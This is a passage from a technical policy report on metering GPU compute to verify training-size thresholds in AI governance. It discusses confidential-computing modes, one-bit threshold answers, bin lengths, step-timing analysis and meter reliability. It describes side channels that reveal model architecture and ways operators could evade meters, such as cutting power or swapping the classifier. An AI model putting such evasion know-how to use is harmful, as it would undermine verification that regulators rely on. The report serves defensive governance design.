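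GPUs also leak information through channels other than their counters. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers recovered models' architecture and hyperparameters from a GPU's magnetic emissions or from traffic on its memory bus. In one experiment, the sensor picked up the magnetic field around the GPU's power cable. *PolicySniff* (2026), a study of what AI agents reveal when they share a GPU with other users, cites NVBleed, an attack that exploits leakage from the links between NVIDIA GPUs. *Reverse Engineering the Memory Layout of GPU Inference*, a forum post, reports using raw performance events to reconstruct how a running model is arranged in memory.

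An external power meter that records a detailed trace could disclose more than an on-chip operation counter that reports one total. For instance, Kimpson's current probe can distinguish training from inference without the operator's help, which the total energy figure for the same period could not do. A treaty that allows external sensors should limit what they record and let the operator inspect them.

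### Confidential computing turns the counters off

Chip makers already treat performance counters as a security risk. On ordinary NVIDIA systems, reading them requires administrator rights, which stops other customers on a shared machine but not the company that runs it.

Confidential computing goes further. It encrypts a customer's data and code and isolates them in hardware, so that even the owner of the server cannot read them. Banks and hospitals can then process sensitive data on rented machines. NVIDIA lists three modes for the H100:

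| Mode | Data protection | Performance counters |
|---|---|---|
| CC-Off | None of the confidential-computing features | Available |
| CC-On | Full | Disabled |
| CC-DevTools | Encryption stays on | Available for developers |

NVIDIA disables the counters to prevent side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from by-products of a computation such as its timing or memory use. The hardware enforces this restriction, according to an article in ACM Queue. Administrators can't get around it through the separate management processor on the server's motherboard either. That processor can normally read performance counters, but in confidential mode the GPU gives it only anonymous information about the card's health (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

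A meter built from today's performance counters would give no readings whenever a customer switched on full-protection mode, which the customer would have a legitimate reason to do. Banning the mode would also remove that protection from companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

CC-DevTools keeps the encryption but opens the detailed counters that allow side-channel attacks, even though the verifier needs only a total. The mode appears in the chip's attestation report, a signed statement of how the chip is configured, so a verifier could confirm that it was on. However, it was designed for developers profiling their own code, not for sending trustworthy readings to an outside party.

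A purpose-built meter could avoid the conflict by keeping its registers unreadable during the job and releasing one signed total at the end. The side channels that NVIDIA wants to block depend mostly on detailed readings, so a single total should be much less dangerous. The existing exception for health information suggests that a chip can release some readings in confidential mode. The manufacturer would have to add another exception for the total, and customers would need proof that it could release nothing else.

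The conflict probably affects few large training runs today. Tinfoil (2026) benchmarked confidential computing in production and measured an 18–32% loss of training throughput on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. With that loss, the 90-day reference run would take 110 to 132 days. Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe a limit of eight GPUs per protected virtual machine, so the reference cluster would need 2,560 virtual machines.

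For inference, however, NVIDIA found that confidential mode added minimal overhead when running a large language model on its newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs under steady load. Tinfoil measured an extra delay per token that ranged from about 1% with well-adapted software to over 100% when few requests were running at once. If confidential inference spreads, a meter that gives no readings in confidential mode will miss any synthetic data and rollouts generated in it.

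Turning off the counters still leaves some information exposed, because a meter on the power supply keeps working and a byte counter in the network might too. In the H100's eight-GPU mode, NVLink traffic isn't encrypted. Blackwell encrypts it, which hides the content of a transfer but not necessarily its size.

Chip designers have their own reason to look for a safe way to share counter data. According to *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025), they could use readings from GPUs in everyday use to improve performance, but existing tools give users no privacy-preserving way to share them. A solution could also help with metering, although a regulator needs a figure for a single customer, while a designer can learn a lot from averages over thousands.

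### Answering only "above" or "below"

The meter could disclose even less by reporting only whether a job used more than 10²⁵ operations. That answer carries at most one bit of information. A reader who knows that the reference model has 400 billion parameters would learn only that it trained on more than about 4 trillion tokens, instead of getting an estimate close to the true 26 trillion. O'Gara and colleagues have a similar goal in proposing verifiable reports of compute that preserve privacy.

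The protection disappears if the verifier can ask repeatedly. The reference cluster executes about 7.9 × 10²³ operations a day, so a daily answer would change from "below" to "above" on day 13. Assuming a steady rate, the verifier could conclude that the 90-day total was between 6.9 × 10²⁵ and 7.5 × 10²⁵. A verifier free to choose the threshold wouldn't have to wait, because each question could halve the remaining range. Ten questions would narrow a total known to lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ to a band about 9 × 10²² wide.

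The meter therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the answers. It should answer only once per job. Because laws may change during a chip's lifetime, it should accept new thresholds, but only through a signed, public update. The chips also have to combine their counts before anyone compares the total with the threshold, because no single chip comes close to it.

A one-bit answer also makes verification harder. Nobody can compare "below" with an energy reading or subtract declared work from it, and a false "below" looks the same as a true one. A guarantee processor could run the cross-checks itself and report whether they passed, but then the verifier would have to trust that processor completely.

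Near the threshold, a meter that reports only "above" or "below" may be wrong even if its count is right. A model that needs 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but heavy recomputation and padding could raise the executed operations to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the meter would report "above". The developer would then have to disclose more to correct the error.

Threshold answers are best suited to routine reports. The full readings would stay sealed inside the meter, and inspectors could open them if the answer is "above" or a cross-check fails. Reporting one of three bands, divided at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, would serve both the European and the American laws. For the reference run, a report of the middle band would reveal only that the training data was between 4 and 42 trillion tokens. A treaty partner that suspects cheating would probably still insist on the readings, because it would have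 little reason to trust an answer it could not check.

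## Choosing the time resolution of the record

Nothing on a chip marks where one job ends and another begins, so a meter that doesn't rely on the operator's scheduling records has to divide its record by time. It can keep one running total, release a separate total for each day or hour (a bin), or release a reading every second. Shorter bins show more precisely when the chip did the work, which helps the verifier but also exposes more about the customer. They don't make the operation count more accurate, because they add up to the same total.

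| Record of one counter over 90 days | Readings per chip | Data for the reference cluster | What becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One total | 1 | 0.16 MB | Amount of work |
| Daily bins | 90 | 15 MB | Start and end of a long run |
| Hourly bins | 2,160 | 350 MB | Pauses and changes of pace |
| One-second readings | 7.8 million | 1.3 TB | Training steps |

*Data sizes assume 8 bytes per reading.*

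### A single lifetime total

A chip's lifetime total starts at zero in the factory and only goes up. The sum of these totals across all of a developer's chips gives an upper bound on the size of any training run done on them, without revealing the developer's schedule.

This limit becomes less useful as the chips age. At 45% of peak, 1,000 reference chips perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold, in about 260 days. From then on, their lifetime total can't rule out a training run above the threshold, even if they have only ever served customers. An inspector who reads the counters every year can subtract the previous reading, which restarts the limit from that date, so the intervals between visits act as very long bins.

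A lifetime total cannot distinguish one large run from many small jobs. It also cannot show whether the work was done before or after a treaty took effect, unless someone read the counter on that date.

### Totals per day or hour

During the reference run, each chip executes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Its hourly bins jump to that level when training starts and drop when it ends. If the developer instead trains ten smaller models one after another on the whole cluster, each takes about nine days. If the chips sit idle for two hours between models, hourly bins would fall to zero nine times, while daily bins would dip by only 8%, which a crash could just as easily cause.

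Bins also show how steady the work is. Pre-training can keep chips busy at nearly the same rate for weeks, whereas customer demand often varies between day and night. But a company can process a long queue of documents at a constant rate too, and training is not perfectly steady. Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that overheating GPUs, busy processors and congested networks can cut training throughput by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift throughput by another 1–2%.

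These disturbances can help show which chips work together. In synchronous training, every chip waits for the slowest one, so a crash or an overheated GPU delays the whole run. If ten models train separately on 2,048 chips each, a crash in one group leaves the other nine running. A verifier who repeatedly sees all 20,480 chips slow down in the same hours has reason to suspect a single run, though a shared power or storage fault could have the same effect. Hourly totals show these disturbances more clearly than daily ones, because a 15-minute stop cuts an hourly total by a quarter but a daily total by only 1%.

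Hourly bins still hide much of what happens during training. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a study of power swings in data centres, large clusters can lose most of their load every few minutes when they save a checkpoint, restart or hit a fault. They also lose most of it every few seconds, at the end of each training step.

### Readings every second

With 26 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, the reference run has about 1.6 million steps. If restarts and other interruptions take up 10% of the 90 days, each step lasts 4.3 seconds. That is within the range of one to ten seconds that *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives for language models on H100s.

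Steps are visible because the chips change activity together. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, describe a computation-heavy phase followed by a communication-heavy phase that needs much less power. A bin blurs this cycle by averaging over it. For a smooth cycle, the share of the swing that survives is:

share of swing left = |sin(πb/T)| ÷ (πb/T)

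Here b is the length of the bin and T is the length of a step. For the reference run, one-second bins keep 91% of the swing, one-minute bins at most 2%, and hourly bins at most 0.04%. If a step lasted exactly one second, one-second bins would keep none of the swing, because every bin would contain one whole step.

In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, this cutoff was sharp. The researchers looked for steps of about 0.7 to 2 seconds in five-minute power traces from a data centre. With two or more readings a second, their method detected nearly all ordinary training at a 1% false-alarm rate. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when each reading was averaged over a full second, even if the meter took 20 readings a second. One-second readings are therefore good enough for the reference run but not for runs with faster steps.

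The step length is fairly easy to extract from a GPU's power and utilization while the job runs, using an algorithm in *Dynamic GPU Energy Optimization for Machine Learning Training Workloads* (2022). Chips in one synchronous run share the same step timing, so a verifier could use that timing to tell ten parallel runs from one. This works less well for low-communication training, where workers can run for many steps without staying in sync.

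#### From step length to the size of a shard

Step timing exposes more when someone combines it with other counters. Suppose an observer sees a reference chip send an average of 3.1 GB per second to other servers, in a cycle that repeats every 4.3 seconds. Multiplying the two gives 13.3 GB per step. With 16-bit gradients and a ring exchange, a chip sends about 4 bytes per step for each parameter it holds:

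parameters per chip ≈ 13.3 billion bytes ÷ 4 bytes = 3.3 billion

The true size of the shard, the part of the model on each chip, is 3.1 billion parameters. The estimate is slightly high because the 13.3 GB includes some pipeline traffic. If the observer also learns that 128 chips hold one copy of the model, they can estimate the whole model at about 430 billion parameters, close to the true 400 billion. They could not work out the model's size from the 90-day byte total alone, because the same total could come from a few large exchanges or many small ones. If the network switches added up the gradients, the estimate would be half the true size.

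The operation counter can also be used to estimate the batch size. The cluster executes about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per step. Dividing this by six times the true number of parameters gives an estimate of 18 million tokens, compared with the actual 16 million.

A verifier can use the same arithmetic to check a declaration. If the developer declares 400 billion parameters and 16 million tokens per batch, 1.6 million steps imply about 6.2 × 10²⁵ model FLOP. A declared total of half that would not match the number of steps.

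#### Telling training from other work

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, published in June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested how long a record their classifier needs by dividing one-second readings from nine chip counters into windows of different lengths. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.15% accuracy using 5-second windows, 98.81% using 10-second windows and 98.21% using 30-second windows. Accuracy did not exceed 99.0% with windows of up to two minutes, and it fell on deliberately disguised workloads.

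Watching for longer therefore adds very little, and a verifier might need only short samples. One 5-second window at a random moment in each hour would take 10,800 readings per counter over the 90 days, instead of 7.8 million. However, the researchers tested only one-second readings, so their results do not show that a classifier could work from hourly bins. The tests also covered only single servers with at most eight GPUs. The classifier mistook about 3% of other work for training, so a verifier should look at many windows before drawing a conclusion.

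Readings taken more often than once a second reveal details of how the developer trains that a verifier does not need in order to estimate compute. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of individual GPUs every 100 milliseconds in 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs that served a model. The fine-tuning traces show forward and backward passes, the number of small batches processed before each weight update, and pauses to save checkpoints.

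Even at this resolution, a regular cycle does not prove that a chip is training. Wang and colleagues found that serving a fixed number of requests at once also produces a repeating pattern, as groups of answers finish and new ones begin. Kimpson and colleagues report that an A100's power management produces a cycle of two to three seconds when the chip's load varies.

Much faster sampling of a single signal may not help either. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe that measured an H200's power ten million times a second. A classifier given five-second traces separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, slightly below the result from nine slow counters. The tasks and data differed, so the comparison is rough.

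### Making the bins reliable

Each bin should hold the difference between two readings of a running total. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* measures energy this way. If the meter misses a reading, two bins merge, but the total still includes all the work. Separate power samples don't record the work done between them. The default setting in NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry* is one collection every 30 seconds, so a power sample would capture one moment in about seven reference steps. Sampling more often has limits too. Yang and colleagues found that an A100 updates its power reading only about every 100 milliseconds.

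#### Alignment and clock drift

The meter should copy all of a chip's counters at the same instant. If it reads the energy counter 10 milliseconds after the operations counter, the mismatch is 1% of a one-second bin but negligible in an hourly one.

Comparing readings from different chips requires their clocks to agree. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 1.7 seconds a day, or about two and a half minutes over the 90 days. That shifts the edges of an hourly bin by 4% of its length, which hardly matters for a total. With one-second readings, the same drift spans 36 training steps and would make chips in the same run appear unrelated. The verifier could correct the drift by sending each chip a signed time message once a day.

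#### Resets and power loss

Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* lists a memory-error count that, like the energy total, restarts when the driver reloads. But there is precedent for a more permanent count in NVIDIA's command-line tool, which distinguishes volatile from aggregate error counts. Its manual states that clearing the aggregate count is not supported on the A100's generation or later ones.

A meter also needs to save its total in memory that survives a power cut. If it saved only once an hour, an operator could cut the power after 59 minutes and erase the record of nearly an hour of work. Saving every minute limits the loss to a minute of work, which is probably less time than a large training job would need to restart. The meter should also count restarts and mark unexplained gaps, and the verifier can treat those gaps as time at peak throughput.

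#### Overflow

A register that counts single operations overflows every eleven and a half hours on a reference chip. It would still give correct hourly bins, because subtracting one reading from the next works after one overflow. Over a day it overflows twice, and the subtraction would give 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, only 4% of the true figure. If the register counted in millions of operations, it would take almost 600 years to overflow at the chip's 16-bit peak.

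The verifier's software should also reject impossible values. Dell's support note *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* shows an error count of 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. That is the largest number a 64-bit register can hold, and the result of subtracting one from zero in it. Dell attributes the value to a miscalculation and recommends a driver update.

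#### Rounding and noise

Rounding hides small changes in the customer's work, but the errors can add up. If a chip executes 1.64 × 10¹⁸ operations every hour and the meter rounds each hourly bin to 1.6 × 10¹⁸, the 90-day total will be 2.4% too low. The meter can prevent this by rounding the running total and releasing the difference between each rounded total and the previous one.

Random noise in the readings mostly cancels out in the total. If the meter adds noise with a standard deviation of 10% to each hourly bin, the error in one chip's 90-day total is only about 0.2%. But an observer can also average out the noise across training steps. Even if the noise in one-second readings were ten times as large as the swing between phases, averaging 10,000 steps would reduce it to a tenth of the swing. Those steps take only 12 hours, though drift in the step length would make the averaging harder.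 Noise therefore hides a single event, such as a crash, better than a pattern that repeats 1.6 million times.

### Processing fine readings on the chip

Household electricity meters raise a similar privacy problem, because frequent readings reveal which appliances people use. *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) cites a study in which an appliance became much harder to detect once readings were too far apart relative to how long it stayed on. *Smart Grid Communications* (2011) describes keeping the infrequent readings that a utility can link to a customer separate from the rest of the data.

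A compute meter could go further by analysing fine readings inside the chip and releasing only coarse bins. Pedersen and colleagues explain that GPUs already report tensor pipe activity this way, giving only its average over each collection period.

For instance, the meter could read nine counters every second and run a classifier on each 5-second window. An hour of readings takes up only about 260 KB. At the end of the hour, the meter would release the number of operations and how many of the 720 windows looked like training, then delete the readings. The verifier would learn that a chip spent the hour training but wouldn't see the step length, so it could no longer calculate the shard size.

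The drawback is that the verifier has to trust the analysis. If the classifier makes a mistake, nobody can re-examine the deleted readings, and improving the classifier would require a firmware update. Rahman and Tajdari want the classifier protected, along with the counters and the connection to the verifier, because an operator could otherwise substitute a version that labels everything as inference.

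The chip could encrypt each hour's fine-grained readings, store them on the operator's disk for a month, and send the verifier a signed digest (a short code that the data would no longer match if anyone altered it). If an hourly bin looked suspicious, an inspector could ask to open the fine-grained readings for that hour alone.

### Matching the interval to the question

A workable rule is to choose the longest bin that is no more than half as long as the shortest event the verifier needs to see. An event that lasts at least two bin lengths always fills at least one bin completely, wherever it starts. For a repeating cycle, the rule gives at least two readings per cycle, which agrees with the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues.

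To find runs above a legal threshold, the shortest event is the fastest run the cluster could complete:

longest bin = threshold ÷ (2 × N × H)

N is the number of chips, and H is the highest peak throughput of one chip. The reference cluster needs at least 2.9 days to perform 10²⁵ operations at its 8-bit peak, so bins can be up to about 1.4 days long, and daily bins are short enough. A cluster ten times as large could finish in seven hours and would need bins of three and a half hours or less.

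| Question | Shortest event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Could these chips have done enough work for a run above the threshold? | Period between inspections | One total |
| When could the reference cluster have trained a model above the EU threshold? | 2.9 days | 1 day |
| Did one run end and another begin? | Two-hour pause | 1 hour |
| Do the chips show the reference run's steps? | 4.3 seconds | 1 second |
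| Do they show steps of one second? | 1 second | Half a second |

The last two questions concern details that the meter can examine on the chip, so it can read its counters much more often than it releases their values.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies similar reasoning to a different kind of record, in which chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights. It recommends saving them as rarely as possible while still reliably detecting every large training run, partly because each snapshot slows the job. It also warns that faster chips and more efficient algorithms will require more samples. A meter's release interval should therefore be adjustable through the same kind of signed, public update used to set a new legal threshold.
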